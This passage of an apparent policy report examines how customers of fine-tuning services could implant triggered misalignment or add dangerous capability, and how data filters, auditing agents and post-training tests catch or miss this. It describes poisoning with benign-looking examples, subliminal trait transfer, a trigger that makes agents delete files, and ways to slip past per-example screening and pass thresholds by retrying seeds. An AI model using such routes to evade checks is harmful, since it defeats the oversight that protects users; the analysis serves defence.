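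Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o's rate of malicious replies was near zero on standard questions and 0.41% in the coding format. A product with a million conversations a day could still produce many malicious replies if its format matched the coding one.

### Traits that leave no mark on the data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that shows no sign of it. A teacher model that already has the trait writes something innocuous, such as sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those sequences picks up the trait. A reviewer could read all of the data and find nothing wrong with it.

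The effect seems to depend on teacher and student starting from the same base model, which makes it less useful to a malicious customer. Egler and colleagues included one such job among their eight attacks but considered it a less likely route, because the customer may need a misaligned teacher with the same architecture. A customer with such a teacher would already have a harmful model and little reason to make another.

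### Who would want this, and how bad it could get

Someone who runs a dishonest product has simpler options than implanting harmful behaviour in the model. They write the model's instructions and the software around it, and can change an answer before the user sees it. If the model refuses to help with a scam, removing its refusals is a more predictable fix. Emergent misalignment is especially unsuitable because they can't choose which answers will be malicious, and users would soon leave a chatbot that praises Nazis.

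An implant makes more sense when somebody will inspect the product before trusting it. A contractor might build a tuned assistant for a client who reads its instructions, tests it and finds nothing wrong. A saboteur might slip bad examples into an honest customer's training file, making that customer a victim too. Wang and colleagues say deliberate poisoning through a fine-tuning service is one way misalignment could arise in practice, and warn that incorrect but innocent-looking data may get past checks for malicious content.

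Most of the resulting harm would fall on individuals, for example through bad medical advice or stolen savings. That can ruin lives, but developers' safety frameworks mostly address events on the scale of a biological attack or a major cyberattack, and Buhl and colleagues' example threshold starts at 1,000 deaths. An implant in a chatbot that only produces text for one user at a time is unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

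An implant in an agent, a model that can act through software tools, might come closer. Matsuoka imagines an organisation that runs the same agent on its programmers' laptops and in its cloud systems. One email containing the trigger reaches all of them. The agents that can only draft text do no damage, but those with permission to delete files destroy the organisation's code and backups. Parts of this scenario have happened separately, but Matsuoka found no public record of the whole sequence up to 5 August 2026. A coding assistant that left security holes in many clients' software could also do widespread damage, and would need no special permissions as long as programmers accepted its code. Shutting down the tuned model wouldn't repair flawed code that clients were already using.

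Developers usually use a helpful-only model to measure how much help a person could get by asking for it, and that measurement also leaves out sabotage. The victims of an implant asked for something harmless, and a model needs no rare skill to write insecure code. An inability argument based on tests of dangerous knowledge therefore doesn't cover this kind of harm, and the developer would need a separate argument about what a tuned model could do to the people who rely on it.

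## Adding dangerous capability

Removing refusals gives a malicious customer access to whatever the model already knows. The customer might also want to teach the model something dangerous that it doesn't know, for example by training it on specialist data. Developers usually measure how dangerous a model could be by testing a helpful-only version, so if customers can train a model to be more dangerous than that version, the tests understate the danger.

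### Exposed skill and added skill

An invented example separates the two effects. Suppose a developer gives three versions of a model the same 100 hard questions about laboratory work.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model as sold | 5, because it refuses most of the questions |
| Helpful-only version | 50 |
| Helpful-only version after further training in biology | 56 |

Of the 51 answers gained, 45 came from removing refusals (50 − 5) and 6 from the biology training (56 − 50). Someone who compared only the first and last rows would think the training had made the model eleven times better at biology. If the model had never refused the questions, the first two rows would be equal and the whole gain would come from added skill.

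The experiments on refusal removal mostly measured how far fine-tuning exposed capabilities the models already had. Murphy and colleagues' tuned models scored about the same as before, or worse, on a general-knowledge exam, as one would expect if the training had only removed refusals.

The helpful-only level depends on how the model is run. The same weights can score higher with a web browser or with several attempts at each question, and a customer may be able to arrange both without any fine-tuning.

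Added skill matters most for a model just below the level its developer considers dangerous, because a small gain could push it past that level. If the model is already past that level, removing its refusals is enough to make it dangerous. If it is far below, neither change is likely to make it dangerous.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, after trying to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined a technically skilled attacker who had good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's reinforcement learning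 system, which trains its reasoning models.

They wanted to know whether the model could reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on a benchmark of difficult science questions. They then trained two specialised versions:

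- For biology, the model learned to search the web while it reasoned. It trained on public and in-house biology questions, including a set aimed at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts.
- For cybersecurity, the model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It had a command line and a web browser. The researchers kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

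OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives many of the human scores used for comparison.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human experts | Maliciously tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | Give accurate information about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; the released model scored 0% because it refused |
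| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that are obscure to people outside the field | 63% for a strong PhD-level expert; 80% for expert consensus | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Fix errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in unpublished procedures written by scientists | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the strong expert |
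| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | Find and exploit software flaws | Not measured | Slightly above the untuned model, within the margin of error |
| Cyber range | Carry out a complete attack on a simulated network | Not measured | 0% without hints |

Biology scores rose substantially, but the researchers attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser. The cybersecurity tests are a better measure of added skill because the original gpt-oss never refused them, and there the gain was too small to tell from chance. Neither training on successful solutions from a stronger model nor letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps added more than four percentage points.

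The researchers attribute most of the failures to problems that had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Its original training had already covered general skills like these, so extra training on hacking puzzles had little left to improve. Browsing didn't help either. The model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of attempts, and it found useful information in only 4%.

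### The comparisons and OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below High, so the researchers used it as a reference point. In biology, the tuned gpt-oss beat a helpful-only o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests and found that the tuned gpt-oss was on average about level with o3. In cybersecurity, all versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, although according to OpenAI the gap on professional puzzles was only three percentage points.

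The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. The researchers hadn't maliciously tuned those models, so the comparison probably understates how dangerous an attacker could make them.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even this training did not bring gpt-oss to the High capability level in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without significantly advancing them, and OpenAI published the weights.

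METR (2025), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considers five of its six urgent requests met. The unmet request was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how far either model was from High.

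The assessment may have depended heavily on ProtocolQA. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception. One outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it is an imperfect measure of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap in the assessment.

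The study may also underestimate what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues say its limits include small training sets, simple tools and a lack of real, previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had halved some of the biology data that gpt-oss saw in pre-training, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The researchers take this as a sign that restoring the data might not bring an attacker quick gains, but they also list restoring it as something that could raise the model's skill.

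### What carries over to a fine-tuning service

The study is most informative about o4-mini, the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning. With refusals removed, o4-mini scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology tests. OpenAI also showed its outside reviewers early results from maliciously tuning o4-mini. If OpenAI's researchers couldn't raise gpt-oss to High capability with the company's best methods, an ordinary customer is unlikely to do so with o4-mini.

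Customers usually have far less compute. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training and an example job that costs $400. At that price, a million dollars would buy 10,000 hours, more than a year of continuous training. The comparison with the study's budget is rough because an hour on the service isn't the same as an hour on one chip. The price doesn't rule out a rich attacker. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement job on its own cloud when the cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further limit on spending.

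The limit on file size matters less, because OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 examples in a reinforcement job and Wallace and colleagues describe their own data as relatively small-scale. They also had biology questions built with specialists, and engineers who knew how to train the model well. Both would be harder for a customer to match than the number of examples.

Customers also have less control over training than OpenAI's team, which trained gpt-oss while it used a browser or a command line over many steps. The standard service samples answers to a prompt and scores them. This difference may be shrinking. According to InfoQ (2025), OpenAI presented reinforcement fine-tuning as better suited to tasks where the model must discover a strategy over many steps, and introduced a version called Agent RFT.

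Without the weights, a customer can't pre-train the model further or give away copies. METR's review left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and then publishes the result. On a closed service, the start-up could let other people use its tuned model but couldn't publish it.

A closed service could be riskier in one respect than the study suggests, because a provider may let customers fine-tune a more capable model than gpt-oss. At the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry. Removing the refusals of a model like that would expose dangerous capabilities before the customer had added any.

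OpenAI no longer accepts new users for fine-tuning, but in April 2026 Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini available from more than 13 cloud regions, at lower rates (Microsoft, 2026).

### What customers gain from small datasets

Commercial fine-tuning has been poor at teaching models new facts. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested three OpenAI models and two Google models after tuning them on recent news, invented people, and changes to medical guidelines and programming tools. The OpenAI models could repeat the training answers almost perfectly after 30 passes over the new facts, while the Google models struggled to memorise them. On reworded questions and questions about what followed from the facts, the five models averaged 37% on new knowledge and 19% on updates to what they already knew.

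In one test, the models learned how much each invented person weighed and then had to say whether they weighed more than a given amount. The best model got 45% of such follow-up questions right, up from 38% before training. A novice following a dangerous procedure would need help when something went wrong, and a model that could only repeat the procedure wouldn't provide it. But these models date from 2024, and newer ones may learn better.

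Reinforcement fine-tuning has done better on narrow tasks. VentureBeat reports that early customers improved tax analysis by 39%, medical coding by 12 points and the extraction of legal citations by 20%. These customers had specialist data and tasks with clear right answers, and OpenAI had an interest in publicising its successes.

An OpenAI tutorial trains o4-mini to predict medical outcomes from accounts of conversations between doctors and patients. PromptLayer, a company that sells tools to AI developers, reports that training on 100 examples raised accuracy by five percentage points. The tutorial used only 100 examples for validation, so if the figure comes from those, the gain is five more correct answers and could be due to chance.

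*Recreating OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025) describes a demonstration in which training on about 1,000 examples let o1-mini outperform the larger o1 at identifying genes that cause rare diseases. In the recreation, a Llama model with 8 billion weights matched one with 70 billion on a similar task. Training on the scale of a customer's fine-tuning job can therefore make a small model as good as a much larger one on a narrow biology task, but this falls far short of the ability to plan and carry out laboratory work.

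Jesson compared the methods on three tasks in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, a post on the blog of TensorZero, whose software the experiments used.

| Task | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting names from text | Improved with 10 examples | Did better still with a larger dataset, at a small fraction of the cost |
| Programming at a command line | Improved with 2 training conversations | Got worse |
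| Customer service | Got worse | Did better than reinforcement fine-tuning |

The programming result is the most relevant to cybersecurity. It seems to conflict with the gpt-oss study, where 264 puzzles produced no clear gain. A model can't learn much programming from two conversations, so the improvement probably came from handling the tools and the format of the test better.

None of these customer-sized experiments measured dangerous skill, so they only suggest what a malicious customer could achieve. Their results fit OpenAI's advice that reinforcement fine-tuning needs a task the model sometimes gets right. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* adds that a grader must score every answer without a person's help. This makes hacking a more natural target than biology for this kind of training, because a program can check whether code breaks into a test server, but someone has to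 try a laboratory procedure to find out whether it works.

### When greater reliability matters

Suppose reinforcement fine-tuning raises a model's success rate on a task from 20% to 60%. A customer who can recognise a correct answer could get almost the same benefit by asking the original model four times, since 1 − 0.8⁴ is 59%. A novice who can't tell good laboratory advice from bad would gain more from the tuned model.

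Reliability also matters for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a task of twenty independent steps about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but that many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

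Fine-tuning on specialist data is of limited use to a malicious customer, because anyone who can write accurate training examples about a weapon already knows what is in them. The danger is greater when the customer passes the tuned model on to people who lack that knowledge, or when the model combines the new data with knowledge from its earlier training. A customer may not need to be an expert, though, because *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, found that a weaker model can gain hazardous skills when fine-tuned on a stronger model's harmless-looking outputs.

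### What capability tests must include

A developer who relies on an inability argument has to test both what the model can do without refusals and what customers could train it to do. That means reporting scores for the model as sold, a helpful-only version, and versions trained further in each dangerous field. The developer should also separate refusals from lack of skill, as METR asked OpenAI to do for gpt-oss, because a few leftover refusals in the helpful-only version would understate the model's capability and overstate the effect of further training.

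The further training should use every method the service offers, with at least as much compute as a determined customer could buy and better data than the customer is likely to have. Customers can tune a model repeatedly, so one short job isn't a sufficient test. The developer should continue until the scores stop rising, and should train specifically on whichever weak skill is keeping the model below the threshold, as OpenAI did with laboratory procedures.

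Tests should also give the tuned models the tools and repeated attempts that customers could give them. Some of the questions should be new, because published ones may have been in the training data. TroubleshootingBench is a good example, since scientists wrote it from procedures that aren't available online.

OpenAI's definition of High concerns how much a model would help a novice, and comparing the model with experts only partly measures this. Most of the tests Wallace and colleagues used are also harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A trial in which novices attempt a safe laboratory task with and without the tuned model would measure the help more directly, but it would be slow and expensive, so a developer could probably run it only for the models closest to the threshold.

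The developer should also publish the thresholds before testing, or at least give them to outside reviewers, which METR suggests as a practical compromise for developers who need to update their thresholds as new tests appear. The developer needs to repeat the tests when it offers a stronger base model or a new training method. For instance, a result for o4-mini trained on single answers wouldn't cover a service that lets customers train a more capable model to use tools over hundreds of steps.

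## Screening the training data

A malicious customer's first obstacle is an automatic check of the training file. Stopping an attack here costs the least, because no one has paid for training yet. The check also stops crude attacks. In the 2023 and 2025 tests, OpenAI's filter rejected files of openly harmful examples, so researchers had to find less obvious data.

### How a file passes or fails

OpenAI starts screening a customer's training and test files when the customer launches a job. Large files take longer, but a customer can reuse a file that has passed without waiting again.

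A typical data filter is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. It reads one example at a time and estimates how severe the content is in each harm category, such as violence or hate. The provider sets two limits. If s(x, c) is the severity of example x in category c, then:

- the filter flags x if s(x, c) > t for any category c;
- the service rejects the file if it contains more than k flagged examples.

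Setting k to zero, so that one flagged example is enough to reject a file, would reject many large files from honest customers. If the filter wrongly flags one innocent example in a thousand, the chance that an innocent file of n examples contains at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 5% for 50 examples and 63% for 1,000. Allowing some flagged examples reduces these rejections but lets some harmful examples through. A fixed limit is safer than a percentage, because the harm seems to depend mainly on the number of harmful examples, and a percentage would allow more of them in larger files.

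### What the providers disclose

OpenAI checks training data with a moderation API and a system powered by GPT-4, according to Cointelegraph's *OpenAI gets lukewarm response to customized AI offering*. OpenAI's fine-tuning guides list 13 harm categories for the tuned model, each with a pass threshold, but give no categories or threshold for the training file.

In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a rejection message saying that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or that it tries to create outputs that violate them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few, but *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* reported that one flagged example was enough to get a job rejected. The rule may have changed, or it may depend on how severe the example is.

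Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives more detail about the filter on its Azure cloud, which looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The job fails if the filter finds harmful content above a set severity level, which Microsoft doesn't publish and customers can't change. The customer is told which categories caused the failure and isn't charged for the job. None of the categories covers malware or fraud, two of the areas where Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data weakened refusals most.

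*The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* (Veeragoni, 2025) quotes a Microsoft rule that excludes individual images from training if they show people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes less about screening. AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* covers access, permissions, file formats and image sizes, but doesn't mention rejection for harmful content. AWS may still have such a check, because Murphy and colleagues recorded data screening when they fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku through Bedrock.

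| Provider | Harm categories for the training file | Threshold | What a rejected customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not given in its fine-tuning guides | Not given | That the file broke the usage policies |
| Microsoft | Violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, self-harm | Fixed, but the level is not public | The categories that failed |
| Amazon | Not given in its list of errors | Not given | Not given |
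| Google | None: Murphy and colleagues found no data screening on Vertex AI in 2025 | None | Does not apply |

Providers have a reason to be vague, since malicious customers would know from a published threshold exactly what would pass. But they can also learn this by trial and error. Microsoft doesn't charge for a rejected file, and OpenAI doesn't bill reinforcement fine-tuning jobs for the time it spends checking data.

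### Honest customers with rejected files

The vagueness also makes it hard for honest customers to fix their files. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who studies political discourse reports that OpenAI rejected a file for GPT-4o mini, although the same task had run on GPT-3.5. The model was supposed to classify the file's text, which included political debate and some crude language. OpenAI's support team suggested removing problematic examples and checking the rest with the Moderation API, a filter that any developer can use. The researcher objected that dropping data would make the results impossible to compare with earlier ones, then tried a public benchmark of tweets, which OpenAI also rejected.

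Other customers found that the Moderation API did not reliably predict what OpenAI would accept. One removed the 17 of 900 examples that the API flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the file. Customers in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* and *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* had the same problem, and the first asked whether OpenAI applies a hidden limit to the combined risk of all the examples. Another customer trained on examples that the API had flagged.

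Screening can also be inconsistent. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer describes running two simultaneous jobs whose data differed only in the label on the instructions in each example. One job finished and the other failed. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, someone reports cutting a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it.

Azure customers have similar complaints. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a classifier project that failed with the message "violence (70)", which probably means 70 flagged lines. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change its content filters, but that approval covered only the finished model. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a message that named violence but gave no line numbers.

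Many of these customers were building classifiers, whose training data is especially hard to screen with a filter that scores the whole example. A company that wants a model to recognise threats has to train it on examples that contain them. The threat is in the user's message, and the model learns to reply with a harmless label such as "threat". One customer in the first thread said the filter made it effectively impossible to train on moderation examples, so it may be blocking people who are trying to build safety tools.

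Scoring only the replies would help these customers but miss attacks in which the harm depends on the request, as in Betley and colleagues' insecure-code file.

Forum posts don't show how common false rejections are, because customers whose files passed have little reason to post, and outsiders can't check whether the rejected files were as harmless as their owners say. OpenAI and Microsoft could resolve this by publishing false positive rates, but their guides don't include any.

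A false rejection before training mostly delays the customer, but one after training can also cost them a lot of money. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer disputes a bill for a job that OpenAI flagged for harassment, apparently after it had trained the model. The customer says the data taught the model a specialised formal language and contained no negative words.

### Why checking each example isn't enough

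A more accurate filter would reject fewer honest files, but if it judged examples one at a time, it would still miss a malicious file whose examples are all harmless. It would flag none of the examples, so the file would pass whatever the value of k. Lowering t wouldn't help much, because the same examples could appear in an honest customer's file, which the filter would then also reject.

Egler and colleagues summarise a formal argument by Davies and colleagues (2025) that the hardest attacks to detect use datasets in which each example is benign on its own, so filtering individual examples by content is insufficient.

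The harm can come from the combination of examples, as with Cloud and colleagues' number sequences, or from how the customer later uses the model, for instance by adding a trigger to its instructions.

Egler and colleagues ran their eight attack files through OpenAI's Moderation API, which flagged nothing in six of them. The other two borrowed examples from HelpSteer, a public dataset. The API flags 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a passage that reflects on death and why people fear it. In one of these two attack files, the API flagged only harmless examples and missed all the harmful ones.

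OpenAI's service still accepted both files, which supports the customers' suspicion that the fine-tuning check and the public API use different rules.

### Reading the file as a whole

A provider can instead have a language model read the training file and judge what the examples would teach together. Egler and colleagues tested this using Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor. It read examples, judged the file's purpose, and gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious jobs and five innocent ones, then measured the detection rate at different false positive rates.

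| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples, and questions to the models before and after tuning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Examples, questions and a summary of the whole file | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |

When the auditor could only read the data, it caught some attacks that the public filter had missed, but at a 1% false positive rate it missed more than three-quarters of the malicious audits. It opened examples one by one, so it could easily overlook a few bad ones in a long file. To produce summaries, a cheaper model read the file in blocks of 100 examples and reported anything suspicious, then condensed its reports. With these summaries, the auditor caught a file that mixed a small amount of harmful data with ordinary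 examples. The researchers tested summaries only with auditors that could also question the models, so it isn't clear how well summaries would work before training.

These rates are rough. The test included only 100 audits of innocent files, spread over five files, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. The attacks all came from published research, and the researchers suspect that Claude's own training data covered sleeper agents, which may explain why it gave the file with a trigger some of its highest risk scores. A new kind of attack would probably be harder to catch. The auditor also gave high scores to an innocent file about proteins and disease, because it classified the contents as false medical information. A provider would expect customers who are biologists to have unusual but legitimate data like this.

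Even a 1% false positive rate creates a lot of work if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs and 10 are malicious. At that rate, an auditor that only reads training examples would flag about two malicious jobs and 100 innocent ones. At a 5% false positive rate, it would flag about four malicious jobs and 500 innocent ones. The provider couldn't reasonably reject all of those customers, so flagged jobs would need a closer look, perhaps by a person. The automated audit is affordable, since one that read examples and questioned the models cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job.

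Safeguards can also prevent a model from auditing dangerous data. Egler and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 as their auditor because the safeguards on the more capable Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to engage with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Providers could avoid this problem because they have access to versions of their own models without those safeguards. A malicious customer might also write examples that distract or mislead the auditor. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

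#### Comparing the file with its stated purpose

Egler and colleagues' auditor didn't know what the customer wanted the model for. If the customer had stated a purpose, the auditor could have checked whether the training data matched it. For example, a company building a moderation tool might need thousands of labeled hateful posts, but it wouldn't make sense for the data to include hateful posts as the model's own replies. A malicious customer could lie about the purpose, but the data would then have to fit the lie. That rules out some attacks, but not those whose data looks like ordinary customer service. Nobody seems to have measured how much a stated purpose improves detection.

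AWS already loosens a different safeguard based on customers' purposes. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), customers with an approved business use can adjust the settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security on Amazon's Nova models, but some controls stay fixed, including those that protect children and privacy. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* describes the settings as controls on what the models generate, so they don't show that AWS relaxes any check on training files. A similar approval for training data would have solved Ayala's problem. It would also give malicious customers a reason to lie about their purpose, so the provider would need to verify who was asking.

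#### Linking a customer's jobs

One fine-tuning job can build on another, so two files that each look harmless may be harmful in combination. A provider that checks each file separately would miss this. It could instead screen all the files used to train a model as one dataset. It could also treat a series of rejected uploads from the same customer as a warning.

Egler and colleagues audited one job at a time, so their results don't show how much comparing jobs would help. Comparing jobs also requires the provider to keep records. Microsoft says it doesn't store training data in connection with its safety evaluations and keeps only the final verdict on whether a model can be deployed. That protects customers' privacy but leaves little to compare. On OpenAI's service, a malicious customer could delete the evidence between jobs unless OpenAI kept at least a summary.

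### When the grader does the teaching

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the training file matters less than the grader. A set of ordinary medical questions would pass any content filter, but a grader that rewarded wrong answers could still teach the model to give bad advice, much as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with o3-mini.

OpenAI's guide describes automated screening of the training and test files but doesn't mention a check on the grader. OpenAI may check the grader without documenting it.

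Graders that use a language model would be easy to inspect because they contain written instructions, which the provider could have an auditor read. Graders written as code are harder to judge. A grader that looks for an exact match rewards whatever matches the reference answers in the file, so the auditor would need to read the grader and the answers together.

Before training, the provider could also run the grader on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, and see which scores higher. Like testing a model, this requires the provider to guess which questions would reveal the problem. A grader that scored answers to general questions normally but rewarded harmful answers on one specialised subject would probably pass.

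The training run gives better evidence, because it shows which answers the grader rewards on the customer's own questions. OpenAI already records the prompts, sampled answers and scores at each validation step. Microsoft keeps similar records at each checkpoint, mainly so that customers can notice when a model scores well without doing the task. A provider could use these records to spot a job in which the highest-scoring answers were becoming more harmful, and stop it before the customer received a model. This wouldn't catch jobs that reward harmless-looking answers, so the provider would still have to test the finished model.

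## Testing the tuned model before release

A training file can pass screening and still produce a harmful model. The provider has another chance to stop it by testing the finished model before the customer uses it. OpenAI and Microsoft both run an automatic test at this point, and researchers have tried more thorough ones.

### The providers' standard tests

OpenAI evaluates each tuned model in 13 categories. Eight concern hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other five are propaganda, two grades of sensitive data, advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and instructions for illicit acts such as shoplifting. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. The customer can then add training examples in those areas and try again.

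*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reproduces the log of a GPT-4o mini fine-tuning job. Training took about 42 minutes and the safety test another 13, after which OpenAI enabled the model. The customer could also use two checkpoints saved earlier in training. The log records a single evaluation and doesn't show whether it covered those checkpoints.

Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the tuned model, as it does with its base models, and looks for harmful replies in the four categories it uses for training files. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* defines a measure for this kind of test, called the defect rate:

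defect rate = test replies above a severity limit ÷ all test replies

A test like this needs two limits, one for how bad a single reply may be and one for how many bad replies are acceptable. Microsoft doesn't publish either limit for tuned models, and customers can't change them. If a model fails, the customer can't deploy it and doesn't pay for the training run.

Microsoft's test became more important when OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service. Microsoft continued to let customers who had signed up by 31 March 2026 tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and it plans to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027.

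Both tests measure how often a model produces objectionable text. Neither provider lists a category for deceiving the user or writing insecure code, and neither describes checking whether training has made the model better at biology or hacking. Standard questions are also unlikely to contain a customer's secret trigger. Passing is therefore reasonable evidence that the customer hasn't openly removed the model's refusals, but weak evidence that the model has no implant or added skill.

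### Different scores from the same recipe

A pass threshold works best if the same model gets roughly the same score each time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by researchers at Canada's National Research Council, tested whether it does. They tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on the harmless Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance choices such as the order of the training examples. Each run made five passes over the data and saved a checkpoint after each one.

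That produced 100 checkpoints. The other 50 came from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which weakened its safety much less than training on answers written by people. New material in the training data therefore seems to do more damage than retraining itself.

The researchers sent each checkpoint 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and another language model judged whether each reply gave substantial help. The harmfulness score is the share of replies that did. After four passes over Dolly, the five Llama models, which differed only in their seeds, scored from 0.73 to 0.82.

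Scores also changed when the researchers tested the same model again, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. One tuned Llama model scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Customers can usually set the temperature, so a provider that tests at only one temperature may miss how the model behaves at another.

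The differences between seeds are partly real differences between models, so the provider is right to test each model instead of approving a recipe. But with a pass threshold, a customer whose model narrowly fails can train on the same file with a new seed and may pass.

The number of questions also affects how often the test gives the wrong result. Suppose a provider accepts harmful answers to up to 5% of the questions in a category and asks 100 questions. A model whose true rate of harmful answers is 3% will fail about 8% of the time, and one whose true rate is 8% will pass about 18% of the time. With 1,000 questions, both errors become rare.

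Testing more categories produces more false alarms. If a harmless model had a 2% chance of failing each of 13 categories by chance, and the categories were independent, it would fail at least one of them 23% of the time. A provider can reduce false alarms by using new questions to retest any model that narrowly fails.

The provider's test can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. The customer says the tuned model failed the safety test, although the same file, seed and settings had earlier produced a model that passed. A reply says OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again, which suggests the fault was OpenAI's. This is one customer's account, but it shows why a provider that changes its test should recheck it against models with known results.

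The Canadian researchers also tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, but these tuned versions were on average less harmful than the original. The scores again varied widely. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after training. However, the tuned models sometimes produced threats and abuse that the original never did, so a low rate of harmful answers can hide a few that are much worse.

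OpenAI also advises customers to run their own safety evaluations. While the researchers were running one, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test questions asked for political persuasion. They dropped those questions and continued. A customer who tests a model thoroughly could be flagged for the same reason.

### An auditor that chooses its own questions

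A fixed test asks every model the same questions, but a malicious customer's file often contains clues about which questions would expose the model. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tried on training files can follow those clues when it can also question the models. The agent, again Claude Sonnet 4, works in turns: it picks a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It has access to the training file, the original model and the tuned model, and it has six tools:

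- opening a single training example;
- getting a summary of the whole file;
- sending the same instructions and question to both models and comparing the answers;
- running a standard test, the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study;
- running that test in a form adapted to the training file, for instance with the customer's own instructions added;
- writing and running short programs.

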